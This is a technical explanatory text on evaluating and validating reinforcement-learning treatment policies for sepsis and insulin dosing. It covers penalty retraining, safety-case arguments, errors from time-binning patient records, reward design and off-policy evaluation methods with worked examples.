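Festor and colleagues then retrained the policy. They kept the original ±100 points for survival or death, but subtracted 30 points whenever a recorded treatment matched one of the four scenarios. They chose 30 by trial and error and report that it was enough to change the policy and no more than necessary. The retrained policy recommended low vasopressor doses more often, probably to treat low blood pressure that the original policy had left untreated. It made 18,929 hazardous choices, 12 per cent fewer than the clinicians but only about 6 per cent (1,150) fewer than the original policy.

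So more than nine in ten of the hazardous choices remained. One reason is that a penalty only puts a price on them. Write *Q* for the value of an action under the original reward. Looking only at the current decision, the retrained policy still prefers a hazardous action *h* to a safer action *a* if

$$Q(s,h)-30 > Q(s,a)$$

Survival and death are 200 points apart, so 30 points correspond to 15 percentage points of survival, ignoring discounting. If estimated survival is higher without treatment by more than that, the policy leaves the patient untreated. In a rarely visited state, a gap this large can be noise, or it can arise because healthier patients received less treatment.

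Grouping patients may also dilute the penalty. If the retrained policy kept the original's 750 clusters of patients, one cluster could contain patients with pressures of 53 and 62, and the policy would have to give them all the same dose. If only a tenth of the untreated patients in that cluster were below 55, the average penalty for withholding treatment would be 3 points, not 30. Even a much larger penalty wouldn't let the policy dose these patients differently, because its states don't record the difference between them.

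A developer can instead set a limit. In a constrained Markov decision process, each unsafe event has a cost *c*, separate from the reward, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest value among those that keep the expected total cost below a limit *d*:

$$\max_{\pi} V(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,c_1+\gamma c_2+\gamma^2 c_3+\cdots\big]\le d$$

*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) also keeps safety apart from reward in a sepsis problem. Its reward depends on organ failure and vasopressor use, while a separate constraint on lactate has a very permissive threshold of 8.5 mmol/L. *Machine Learning Approaches to Optimise the Management of Patients with Sepsis* (Komorowski, 2019) includes a lactate of 2 or more in its definition of septic shock, and the invented patient was seriously ill at 4.1. A constraint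 on an expected total also permits some violations, as long as the average stays low. To exclude a dose altogether, the developer needs a hard rule, or shield, that replaces the dose before anyone sees the recommendation.

### An estimated value of 99.5

Festor and colleagues conclude that the retraining improved safety without seriously harming performance. They used off-policy evaluation to estimate each policy's value from past patients' data, and got 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and about 0 for the clinicians' policy.

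The reward scale gives a way to check these figures. Komorowski and colleagues reported that 18.9 per cent of the patients in their MIMIC-III data died within 90 days. Without discounting, the clinicians' value should therefore be about

$$0.811\times100-0.189\times100=62.2$$

Discounting over the full 72 hours in four-hour steps lowers this to about 52. A value of 0 would mean roughly half the patients died. The penalties can't explain the gap, because the clinicians' figure doesn't include them.

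The policy's figure is even harder to believe. Without discounting, 99.5 means that 99.75 per cent of patients survive, or one death among 400 patients, compared with about 76 under the clinicians. Changing fluid and vasopressor doses couldn't plausibly prevent that many deaths, since many patients with sepsis die of cancer, heart disease or an infection that antibiotics can't control. With the 2018 discount factor of 0.99, the figure is nearly impossible even in theory, because a reward of 100 that arrives one step late is worth only 99.

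The team may have used shorter time steps or more patients than the 2018 study. That study's admissions, cut into four-hour blocks, would give at most about 307,000 data points, less than a third of the number here. With hourly steps and the same discount factor, the clinicians' value would be about 30 over a full 72 hours, which is closer to 0, but 99.5 would be even harder to reach. Alternatively, the evaluation may have given nearly all the weight to a few patients who happened to survive. That would also fit the reported spread, since the middle half of the 2,000 resampled estimates for the original policy all came to 99.5.

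The fall from 99.5 to 90 is just as hard to interpret, because the second figure includes the penalties. If both estimates were sound, a drop of 9.5 points could mean one penalised choice for every three patients, or nearly five more deaths per 100 patients. Scoring both policies with the original reward would have distinguished these explanations. The counts of hazardous choices are still valid because they don't depend on these values, but the values are not evidence that the policy helps patients or that the penalty was harmless.

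### A partial argument for the vasopressor adviser

Only the vasopressor half of scenario A from the AI Clinician's safety case applies to the vasopressor adviser. The adviser doesn't recommend fluid, so scenarios C and D don't apply. Scenario B can't occur as written because the adviser never suggests more than 0.5 micrograms per kilogram per minute, though a dose of 0.4 may still be far too much for a patient with high blood pressure.

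The top claim of the invented argument is that, within its intended use, the adviser causes at most one harmful dose per 1,000 patient-days to reach a patient. The table breaks this into six smaller claims. The last column lists defeaters, which are findings that would leave a claim unsupported even if its evidence is genuine.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The requirements cover the important hazards | A HAZOP with intensive-care doctors, nurses and pharmacists, a review of past incidents on the unit, and expert review of every threshold | A dose that meets every requirement but that independent doctors call dangerous |
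| 2. The records can support the doses the policy suggests | Counts of similar patients at each rate, and a check of what doctors knew when they chose it | Suggested rates that few such patients received, or an important reason for treatment that the records omit |
| 3. The policy meets the requirements | Independent tests on unseen patients and borderline cases, plus simulated courses of treatment | A breach of the limit on dose changes, or a failure rate above the agreed level in any important group |
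| 4. Following the advice is at least as good for patients as usual care | An estimate from past patients that survives basic checks, followed by a trial | An impossible estimate, or one that reverses under another reasonable analysis |
| 5. Doctors reject most of the harmful doses that remain | Tests in which doctors see deliberately wrong suggestions | Doctors who accept wrong doses about as often as right ones |
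| 6. The unit still matches the assumptions | Monitoring of patients, missing inputs and use in emergencies | A new sepsis protocol, a change of pressure monitor, or regular use while patients are collapsing |

The claims depend on one another. With reviews every four hours, 1,000 patient-days contain 6,000 suggestions. If doctors stop nine out of ten harmful doses, the policy can suggest ten harmful doses in those 6,000, or 1 in 600, and meet the top claim. To support that rate with 95 per cent confidence, the verification team would need about 1,800 independent suggestions without a single harmful one. If doctors stop only half, the permitted rate drops to 1 in 3,000 and the team would need about 9,000. A poor result for claim 5 can therefore mean that a good result for claim 3 is no longer enough, even though the policy has not changed.

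Even this calculation is optimistic. Suggestions for the same patient resemble one another, so the team learns much less from 1,800 suggestions for 100 patients than from 1,800 suggestions for different patients. Doctors are also more likely to miss a harmful dose that looks reasonable, and a policy trained on doctors' past decisions may suggest such doses. The tests for claim 5 should use wrong doses that the policy has suggested, because doctors will easily spot absurd ones.

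The retrained AI Clinician made a hazardous choice at about 1 in 52 data points. Many of those choices may have been harmless, so the figure isn't directly comparable with 1 in 600. But a developer who wanted to use such a policy would have to show that at least nine in ten of the choices were harmless, or add a shield that blocks them.

### Confirmation bias

A long-standing objection to safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. A team starts with the claim that its system is safe at the top of the diagram, so it will tend to look for supporting evidence and to read doubtful results favourably.

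This objection applies to the AI Clinician study, though it does not imply bad faith. People who had built the policy helped to choose the scenarios. The team adjusted the penalty until the policy changed, and counted hazardous choices in the training data rather than in unseen data. The team then concluded that the usual trade-off between performance and safety was not really apparent, even though its own value estimates should have raised doubts. The paper lists many other limitations, but they did not change its favourable conclusion.

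The main protection in AMLAS is independence between developers and verifiers. Hawkins and colleagues want the degree of separation to match the stakes, so a critical system's verifiers may come from another organisation. They also tell verifiers to gather data that could break the model. In the vehicle demonstration, this approach found failures near the obstacle that 1,000 random trials had missed, although both "teams" were roles in a single paper. After such failures, Imrie and colleagues advise reconsidering the training, internal test and verification plans. That may be sensible, but a team could also revise the verification plan to make it easier to pass, so a hospital should ask to see the earlier plans and their results.

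Another defence is that writing out the argument makes its weak points easier to find. Each AMLAS stage requires the team to state its assumptions, trade-offs and uncertainties, and critics can use a column of defeaters to see where to attack. A developer who publishes only a performance score makes many of the same choices about hazards, thresholds and data, but outsiders have a harder time finding them. This is a good reason to prefer a safety case to a score alone, but only if somebody with the time and the data actually challenges the argument.

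Neither defence would catch a hazard missing from the list, because verifiers test only the requirements they receive. A hospital could ask a nurse, a pharmacist and a doctor from elsewhere to write their own hazard list for the adviser before they see the developer's. Any hazard that appears only on their list needs a requirement, or a written reason for leaving it out, before testing begins.

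## Checking the patient records and the problem set-up

One claim in the vasopressor adviser's safety argument is that past records can support the doses it suggests. The developers have to build the states, actions and rewards from hospital charts, and a mistake at this point affects every later result. Such a mistake is also easy to miss, because developers usually prepare the test data the same way as the training data.

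### From a hospital chart to fixed time steps

Nurses may chart a patient's blood pressure every few minutes in a crisis and every hour on a quiet night. Laboratory results arrive at irregular times, and a doctor may change an infusion twice in ten minutes and then leave it alone until evening. A standard Markov decision process can't represent these uneven gaps, because it treats all steps as equally long. Researchers therefore usually *resample* the chart by cutting it into windows of equal length, often called bins, and reducing each bin to a single row with the average of each measurement and the total or average dose of each treatment.

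Of the 50 offline studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 used resampled data. Only one, on warfarin dosing, modelled the irregular gaps between decisions. Sepsis studies usually use four-hour windows, as the AI Clinician did. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier sepsis studies, ten of which used only four-hour steps.

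An invented patient on an insulin infusion shows what can go wrong.

| Time | Glucose (mmol/L) | Insulin (units per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| 08:40 | 7.2 | 2 |
| 11:10 | 7.6 | 2 |
| 13:00 | 15.8 | 2 |
| 13:15 | | Nurse raises it to 5 |
| 15:30 | 10.2 | 5 |
| 17:00 | 7.0 | 5 |
| 17:10 | | Nurse lowers it to 2 |
| 19:30 | 6.6 | 2 |

The chart clearly shows that his glucose jumped, the nurse raised the insulin 15 minutes later, and his glucose then came down. Grouping the chart into four-hour windows reduces it to three rows.

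| Window | Average glucose | Average insulin |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 to 12:00 | 7.4 | 2.0 |
| 12:00 to 16:00 | 13.0 | 4.1 |
| 16:00 to 20:00 | 6.8 | 2.9 |

The researcher must now decide which glucose value to use as the state in which the nurse chose 4.1 units. The 13.0 in the same row is a poor choice because that average includes the 15:30 reading, which came after the nurse had raised the insulin and was partly a result of it. A policy in use would also not have this average if it had to choose a rate at noon. The latest complete average would be 7.4.

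### States that contain the future

Tang, Yao and colleagues studied this mistake in *Off by a beat* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026). Emory University, where Tang works, reports that about 80 per cent of the sepsis papers they examined contained it, including some of their own earlier work.

In sepsis, the mistake can make a needed treatment look unnecessary. Suppose the woman with pneumonia has hourly pressure readings of 61, 68, 70 and 71 from noon, and her doctors start noradrenaline at noon because of the 61. The window's average is 67.5, above the traditional target of 65, so in the training data her doctors appear to give a vasopressor to a patient whose pressure looks adequate. The patients whose average stays at 61 are mostly those who got no vasopressor or didn't respond to it.

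According to Emory University, sepsis policies trained on misaligned data would overtreat or undertreat in nearly half of patient states. In the team's simulations, a policy trained on misaligned data did not change mortality, while one trained on correctly aligned data reduced it by 8 to 10 per cent. The simulations are better evidence that alignment matters than that a well-aligned policy would save lives in a real unit. The flawed policy still scores well if the test data are misaligned in the same way.

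To correct this, Tang and colleagues propose shifting the actions by one step, so that the state from one window is paired with the treatment in the next. Sun and Tang use this pairing. It needs no new algorithm, and it keeps measurements taken after a decision out of the state.

### How the correction can reverse cause and effect

With the correction, the insulin patient's state is 7.4, the action is 4.1 units per hour, and the next state is 13.0. It now looks as if the nurse doubled the insulin of a man with normal glucose, and his glucose then nearly doubled. The high reading prompted the increase but now appears to result from it. An algorithm that learns from many such rows may estimate that insulin raises glucose.

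Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in the MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on insulin infusions. They found about 41,400 pairs in which a glucose reading above 10.0 mmol/L preceded an increase in insulin, or a reading below 3.9 mmol/L preceded a reduction or a stop. In over 70 per cent of these pairs, the reading and the response fell within the same window, so the one-step shift would reverse their order. The share was already high with one-hour windows and grew as the windows widened.

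Shorter windows help little because staff respond quickly. The median delay between a high reading and the increase in insulin was 14 minutes. If two events are 14 minutes apart and the windows start at arbitrary times, the chance that both fall in the same window is 46 in 60, or 77 per cent, for a one-hour window and 94 per cent for a four-hour window. The figures for vasopressors may differ, but a doctor who sees a blood pressure of 45 also responds within minutes, so a sepsis developer should expect the same problem.

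Averaging causes other errors too. A dangerously low glucose of 3.0 and a later reading of 9.0 average to a normal 6.0. If a nurse changes the infusion three times in one window, the data contain a single averaged dose that nobody chose.

### An experiment with 30 virtual patients

To test whether this damage makes policies worse, Frost and colleagues used the UVA/Padova simulator, a computer model of type 1 diabetes that can replace animal studies of insulin controllers. They changed it so that the time between insulin decisions varied randomly from ten minutes to two hours. A competent but imperfect policy treated the virtual patients, in place of the clinicians whose records the algorithms would learn from.

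The team prepared these records in four ways. One version kept the original decision times, and another treated every ten minutes as a separate decision. The other two used two-hour and four-hour windows, with the one-step shift already applied. The team trained three algorithms on each version, 50 times each, and tested the resulting policies on six virtual patients left out of the training data.

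Two of the algorithms, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, are designed to improve on the treatment in the records. The third, behavioural cloning, only imitates it. Implicit and conservative Q-learning both clearly beat the simulated clinicians when trained on data with the original timings. With four-hour windows, every algorithm did worse than the simulated clinicians, and up to 60 per cent worse than with the original timings. When behavioural cloning was trained on windowed data, nearly all its test runs ended early because glucose had fallen below 0.6 mmol/L or risen above 33.3 mmol/L.

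The ten-minute version did better than the windows but still worse than the original timings. Frost and colleagues suggest that splitting one two-hour infusion into twelve decisions gives a policy twelve chances to make an error and drift into unfamiliar states. A dose meant to last ten minutes may also run for two hours if nobody returns sooner.

The team then estimated each policy's performance from the records alone, using fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method. For policies trained on windowed data, the estimates were 1.5 to 3 times better than the results in the simulator. With the original timings, the estimates were reasonably accurate. A developer who had only the windowed records would have seen what looked like a large improvement, and might have proposed a trial of a policy that was worse than existing care.

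The loss may not be the same size in a hospital. The intervals between decisions did not depend on how ill the virtual patients were, whereas real doctors return sooner to a patient who is deteriorating. The simulator supplied only four inputs, so averaging one of them may have done more harm than it would in a sepsis record with dozens. The policies trained on four-hour windows never ran on a four-hour schedule, because every test let them change the dose at least every two hours. Part of the loss may come from that mismatch, so a sepsis adviser used every four hours might lose less, although its training data could still contain reversed pairs.

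### Keeping the real decision times

Frost and colleagues recommend keeping the natural intervals and using a *semi-Markov decision process*, in which each decision lasts as long as it did in reality. The algorithm estimates the value of an action as

$$Q(s,a)\approx r+\gamma^{\Delta t}\,V(s')$$

where Δ*t* is the time until the next decision, *r* is the discounted reward collected in the meantime, and *V*(*s′*) is the value of the patient's state at that next decision. With time in ten-minute units and γ = 0.99, that later value counts for 97 per cent after half an hour and 79 per cent after four hours. *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare* (2022) gives a way to adapt nearly any offline method that learns action values, so the mathematics is not the main obstacle.

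Decisions are harder to find in hospital records than in the simulator, which marked every one. A doctor who examines a patient and deliberately keeps the dose the same may leave no trace of that decision in the chart. If a developer counts only dose changes as decisions, the policy never learns from the decisions to wait.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* (2020), Lu, Shahn and colleagues used a compromise. They began with one-hour windows, but if a treatment occurred inside a window, they ended it at that moment and moved later measurements into the next one. For the insulin patient, a window would run from 12:15 to 13:15, so the state would contain the reading of 15.8 and nothing from after the insulin change. This keeps causes before effects, but the gaps between states now vary, and a standard algorithm ignores that variation.

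### The length of a time step

Sun and Tang tested how much step length matters in sepsis. They used 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III and trained policies with steps of one, two, four and eight hours, keeping the patients and the learning method the same. The reward was 100 for survival and 0 for death, and they did not discount it in the evaluation, so a policy's estimated value is the percentage of patients expected to survive. They scored every policy on test data divided into steps of each of the four lengths.

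The table shows results on the one-hour test data for the more stable of the two training methods. The effective sample size is roughly the number of patients the estimate actually depends on, because patients whose treatment differed from the policy's recommendations get little weight.

| Policy's time step | Estimated survival (%) | 95% interval | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 to 97.9 | 48 |
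| 2 hours | 96.3 | 94.1 to 98.0 | 47 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 94.0 to 99.4 | 26 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.6 to 96.4 | 50 |

Under the clinicians' care, 94.1 per cent of patients survived. Sun and Tang conclude from the test data as a whole that time steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable policies with this training method. The evidence that these policies do better than the clinicians is weak, because only the two-hour policy's interval lies above the clinicians' result, by 0.03 percentage points. The test set had about 2,750 patients, but an effective sample of 47 would contain only about three deaths at the clinicians' death rate.

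When the test data were divided into eight-hour time steps, the effective sample size rose above 300, because a policy that makes fewer decisions has fewer chances to disagree with the clinicians. Shorter steps track the patient's condition more closely but leave less evidence for judging the policy.

The comparison of step lengths also changed how much the policies valued distant survival, because Sun and Tang trained every policy with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Over 80 hours, the longest period in their data, the value of survival shrinks to 45 per cent of its original level with one-hour steps, but only to 90 per cent with eight-hour steps. A developer who compares step lengths should keep the discount per hour the same.

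### Choosing the reward

Survival matters most to patients, but a 72-hour record with a decision every four hours has 18 decisions and only one survival outcome to learn from. A strong patient may survive poor treatment, and a very sick one may die despite good treatment. *medR* (2026), which proposes rewards for stabilising the patient, warns that an algorithm can learn "superstitious" patterns from such outcomes. In its tests, a policy trained on mortality alone agreed less with the treatment survivors had received than policies trained with other rewards did. Agreement with survivors' treatment is a weak standard, however, because many of them would have lived under almost any treatment.

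Length of stay is easy to measure, and hospitals care about it, but it is dangerous as the only reward because a patient who dies on the second day has a shorter stay than one who goes home on the ninth. The developer has to add a penalty for death, and the size of that penalty determines how many days in hospital count as much as one death.

Another option is to reward surrogate measures, which are signs of progress that appear before the final outcome. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2017) used lactate and the SOFA score, which rises as organs fail. After each step, the reward was

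$$r=C_0\,\mathbb{1}[\text{SOFA unchanged and above 0}]+C_1\,\Delta\text{SOFA}+C_2\tanh(\Delta\text{lactate})$$

The symbol 𝟙 equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, Δ means the change since the last step, and tanh limits the effect of a large change in lactate. The constants are negative, so the policy loses points when organ failure persists or worsens and gains points when it improves. At the end, the policy gains 15 points if the patient survives the intensive-care stay and loses 15 if the patient dies. The designers kept the earlier rewards small so that they wouldn't outweigh this final one.

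*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021), a review, notes that a policy trained with such a reward recommended lower doses of both vasopressor and fluid for severely ill patients, which could leave dangerously low blood pressure untreated. The reward may not be the cause, though, because high doses can look harmful when the sickest patients received them. To isolate the effect of the reward, a developer has to change only the reward. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) does this by training every policy with the same algorithm and settings.

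Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, tried 14 rewards on Korean records of drug treatment to prevent clots after a stroke. The main comparisons covered 44,894 patients, and the outcome was disability after three months. With a typical reward, the learned policy seemed slightly better than the doctors. Adding a penalty for early deterioration strengthened the result, to a gain of 0.0101 (*p* = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's disability and risk of deterioration from information available before treatment, and subtracted these predictions from the reward. The gain fell to 0.0025, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

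In theory, the subtraction should not change the gap between the policy's value and the doctors'. Both start with the same patients, so subtracting a number that depends only on a patient's condition before treatment lowers both values equally. The subtraction is a useful check because, if the gap shrinks, the original gap may have partly reflected differences in how ill the patients were. Rhee's result is less clear-cut, because the new reward also dropped a separate penalty for death and a bonus for good recovery. By Rhee's own estimate, the predictions could also absorb about a quarter of a real treatment effect. The study is a preprint by a single author at a company.

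In Rhee's study, one part of the typical reward depended on a stroke score taken 24 hours after admission, which was missing from about 80 per cent of the records. Rhee set that part to zero when the score was missing, so the algorithm received the same neutral value whether those patients had improved or deteriorated.

### What the state leaves out

Suppose two patients have the same blood pressure of 61 and identical blood test results, but one has received one litre of fluid since admission and the other six. If the state omits past treatment, the policy must give both the same dose. Lu and colleagues report that several earlier policies did omit it. Their designers in effect assumed that past treatment affects the future only through the measurements in the state. Lu and colleagues consider this assumption usually false because vasopressors, for instance, can have serious long-term effects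 on the heart and blood vessels that short-term measurements don't show.

One study trained sepsis policies with and without the total past doses of fluid and vasopressor, and found that this choice affected the learned policy. The researchers take this as clear guidance to include past treatment. The policy was also sensitive to the length of the window, the reward, the type of neural network that summarised the patient's history, and the random numbers used to start training. There is no medical reason for a patient's dose to depend on those random numbers, so that result is a warning about the method.

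The state must include every important factor that influenced both the doctors' choice of treatment and the outcome, or the estimated effects of treatment will be biased. It must also include factors that change how well a treatment works, such as heart failure.

### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer needs the original time-stamped records and the program that converts them, because the finished rows hide many of these faults.

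| Check | How to run it | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Input times | Pick 50 doses at random and find when staff recorded each input | An input dates from after the dose |
| Cause and effect | Count how often an abnormal reading and the response to it share a window | Most pairs do, as with insulin in MIMIC-IV |
| Hidden extremes | Compare the original readings with the window averages | A pressure of 50 vanishes into an average of 66 |
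| Missing values | Count the gaps that the program filled with zeros or old readings | Most values of a key input or reward are substitutes |
| Step length | Retrain with one-, two- and four-hour steps and the same discount per hour | Many patients' recommended doses change by more than one level |
| Reward | Retrain with a different reward and nothing else changed | The sickest patients get more treatment under one reward and less under another |
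| Severity | Subtract the outcome predicted before treatment from the reward | The gain over clinicians disappears |
| Past treatment | Give the policy two patients who differ only in the fluid they have received | It gives the same advice after one litre as after six |
| Chance | Retrain with new random starting numbers | Recommended doses change although the data did not |
| Test data | Evaluate the policy again on records with the original timings | The gain appears only in the resampled records |

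The check on input times should come first, because if states contain measurements taken after the decision, the developer has to rebuild the data before relying on any estimate of the policy's benefit.

Failures in the retraining checks are harder to resolve because, as Lu and colleagues point out, there is no ground truth to show which version of a policy is best. If two reasonable set-ups recommend very different doses, the developer shouldn't choose between them by estimated value alone, because faults in a set-up may also distort its estimate. The vasopressor adviser could instead show no dose for states in which the versions disagree. The developer would then need to report how many patients would get no advice, since the adviser may not be worth using if that is most of them.

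## Estimating a policy's effect from past patients

One claim in the vasopressor adviser's safety argument is that following its advice is at least as good for patients as usual care. Before a trial, the only evidence for this claim comes from the records of patients whom doctors treated without its advice. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how patients would have fared under the adviser's policy.

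### Importance sampling

Suppose a group of past patients were in the same recorded state as the woman with pneumonia at noon, with a pressure of 61. Doctors started noradrenaline in 40 per cent of them, and the policy would start it in all of them. If nothing outside the recorded state both influenced the doctors' choices and affects survival, the treated patients are a fair sample of the group, and each can stand for 2.5 patients. Importance sampling applies this weighting to a whole course of treatment.

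Write *b*(*a* | *s*) for the probability that doctors choose action *a* in state *s*, and π(*a* | *s*) for the probability that the policy does. Under the doctors, a trajectory τ has the probability

$$p_b(\tau)=d(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} b(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

where *d*(*s*₁) is the probability of the starting state, and the *T* above the product sign is the number of decisions. Under the policy, π replaces *b* and everything else stays the same, because a patient's body responds to a dose in the same way whoever chose it. Dividing one probability by the other therefore cancels the starting state and the transitions, and leaves a weight that depends only on the choices:

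$$w=\frac{p_\pi(\tau)}{p_b(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The policy's value is the average of *wG* over the doctors' patients, where *G* is a patient's total discounted reward. With *n* patients, the estimate is

$$\hat V_{IS}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i G_i$$

Calculating an importance-sampling estimate of a policy's effect doesn't require a model of the patient's physiology. If the policy always picks a single dose in a given situation, a patient's weight in the estimate is zero if the doctors ever chose a different one.

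The estimate depends on three assumptions. In each state, doctors must sometimes have chosen every action the policy would choose there. Tang and Wiens (2023) call this common support in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*. The record must also contain everything that influenced both the doctors' choices and the outcome, which is called sequential ignorability. Finally, the developer must estimate *b* well, because hospitals record the dose but not the probability of choosing it. Small errors in *b* multiply over successive decisions. If doctors chose the policy's dose 60 per cent of the time and the developer's model puts this at 50 per cent, the weight after ten decisions is about six times too large.

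*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

$$\hat V_{WIS}=\frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weighted version keeps the estimate within the range of rewards that real patients received, whereas the ordinary version can exceed the best possible outcome when too many patients match by chance. The weighted version also varies much less from sample to sample, but has some bias in small samples. Both versions need the same three assumptions.

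### How few patients match

Suppose clinicians choose the policy's dose 60 per cent of the time, independently at each of ten decisions. About 0.6 per cent of patients (0.6¹⁰) would then match the policy throughout. The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 admissions, of which about 103 would match, each with a weight of 165. The other 16,980 would contribute nothing to an estimate based on survival. Over the 18 decisions of a full 72-hour record, the expected number of admissions that match throughout is fewer than two. With 25 per cent agreement over ten decisions, the expected number is 0.016, so almost certainly none would match.

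The weights are rarely equal, which makes matters worse. The effective sample size takes this into account:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If all 103 matching patients have a weight of 165, the effective sample size is 103. But if three of them twice received a dose that doctors choose only 11 per cent of the time in that state, those three each have a weight of about 4,900. Together they account for nearly half the total weight, so the policy looks excellent if they happened to live. The effective sample size falls to 13 and, with survival near 80 per cent, the margin of error grows from about 8 percentage points to about 22.

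Tang and Wiens describe per-decision importance sampling, a version that weights each reward only by the decisions made before it. This helps when a reward arrives early, such as one for an improvement in lactate after four hours, but not when the reward depends on survival at the end.

Tang and Wiens also propose asking doctors to review past cases and estimate what would have happened under a dose the patient didn't receive. Adding these answers to the records as extra patients biases the result. In their smallest example, two equally common kinds of patient have rewards of 1 and 0 whatever the treatment, so every policy is worth 0.5. One added answer about the first kind makes it look twice as common as the second, and the estimate rises to 0.67. Their method instead splits each real patient's weight between the recorded outcome and the doctor's answer. It worked better than ordinary importance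 sampling in toy problems and a simulator, even with imperfect answers. But when doctors avoid a particular sepsis dose, their answers about it may reflect the beliefs that led them to avoid it.

### Fitted Q evaluation and doubly robust estimation

Fitted Q evaluation uses regression in place of matching. The developer fits a model that predicts the value of each action in each state, and repeatedly updates it so that

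$$\hat Q_{k+1}(s,a)\approx r+\gamma\,\hat Q_k\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

Here *r* is the recorded reward, *s′* is the recorded next state, and π(*s′*) is the dose the policy would give in that state. Once the predictions stop changing, the estimate is the average of Q̂(*s*₁, π(*s*₁)) over the patients' starting states. Every recorded step helps to fit the model, so patients whose treatment departs from the policy after one decision still contribute to the estimate.

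The method needs a state that captures all the relevant history and a model flexible enough to fit the true values. It still needs the doctors to have tried the policy's doses. Where they haven't, the regression extrapolates from other patients without warning. Frost and colleagues found the method badly overoptimistic when measurements and treatments were misaligned in time.

Doubly robust estimation combines regression with weighting. For a single decision,

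$$\hat V_{DR}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\hat Q\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big)+w_i\big(r_i-\hat Q(s_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose the model predicts 90 per cent survival on noradrenaline, but only 80 per cent of those who received it survived. The second term subtracts the 10 points. For a longer course, the calculation starts at the last decision and works backwards:

$$\hat V_t=\hat Q\big(s_t,\pi(s_t)\big)+\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big(r_t+\gamma \hat V_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

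With enough data, the estimate is right if either the value model or the model of the doctors' choices is right. But both can be wrong in the same direction if the record omits something important. Where no patient received the policy's dose, the correction term is zero and the estimate depends entirely on the value model.

### Why a policy that never treats can score well

Sepsis researchers expose faulty evaluations by testing them on an absurd policy that never gives fluid or vasopressor. In an invented example of 1,000 patients, 800 are severely ill and 200 are mildly ill. Doctors treat all the severely ill patients, and 75 per cent of them survive. They leave half of the mildly ill patients untreated, and 98 per cent survive with or without treatment. Overall survival is 79.6 per cent.

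Only the 100 untreated mild patients match the never-treat policy, so weighted importance sampling estimates its survival at 98 per cent. The calculation excludes the 800 severely ill patients, many of whom would die without treatment. The estimate from ordinary importance sampling depends on how the developer codes the reward. It is 19.6 per cent if survival is 1 and death is 0, but 99.6 per cent if survival is 0 and death is −1. The method counts the missing patients as zeros, which means death in the first coding and survival in the second. Tang and Wiens show that, in general, the error equals the negative of the expected reward of the unsupported actions.

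A reviewer can detect this problem from the weights without looking at the outcomes. The weights should average about 1 if common support holds, but here they average 0.2 because the estimate covers only the fifth of patients with mild illness. A reviewer should ask for that average and for the estimated values of never treating, always treating and treating at random. If the never-treat policy scores higher than the clinicians, a high score for the learned policy is weak evidence that it works.

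Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value also tends to overstate how good that policy is. If a developer estimates the value of 500 equally good policies with independent errors, the highest estimate will be too high by about three standard errors. The AI Clinician's test on a second database reduced this risk. Testing the chosen policy on a second data set removes the error caused by selection, but not a bias that both data sets share.

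### Hidden reasons for treatment

Doctors see things that nobody enters in the record. In *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2021), the learned sepsis policies consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death. Clinicians had given them to such patients only about 40 per cent of the time, and much less in the last ten hours. This may have been partly because some families had decided, after talking to the doctor, to stop extraordinary measures, which the data didn't show. An algorithm trained on such records may wrongly attribute these patients' deaths to the lack of vasopressors.

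Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how strongly such a hidden factor can affect treatment. For two patients with the same recorded history *h* but different hidden factors *u* and *u′*, they assume

$$\frac{b(a\mid h,u)\,/\,b(a'\mid h,u)}{b(a\mid h,u')\,/\,b(a'\mid h,u')}\le\Gamma$$

Γ = 1 means there is no hidden confounding, and Γ = 2 means a hidden factor can at most double the odds of one treatment over another.

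Even Γ = 2 badly biases the estimate if the factor affects every decision. In Namkoong and colleagues' toy example, half the patients will do well and half badly, whether or not they are treated. Doctors can sense the prognosis, so at each decision they treat those who will do well 59 per cent of the time and the others 41 per cent. After ten decisions, 32 of every 33 patients who were treated every time are ones who will do well. Importance sampling therefore estimates a 97 per cent success rate for an always-treat policy and 3 per cent for a never-treat policy, although the true rate for both is 50 per cent. Data from more patients would make these estimates more precise without reducing the bias.

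A sensitivity bound gives the lowest and highest values consistent with a chosen Γ. Namkoong and colleagues derive useful bounds when hidden factors affect only one decision. In an invented example, half of the patients with the same recorded state received noradrenaline, and 80 per cent of them survived. Of the half who didn't receive it, 72 per cent survived. Survival under usual care is therefore 76 per cent, and the estimate for a policy that gives everyone noradrenaline is 80 per cent.

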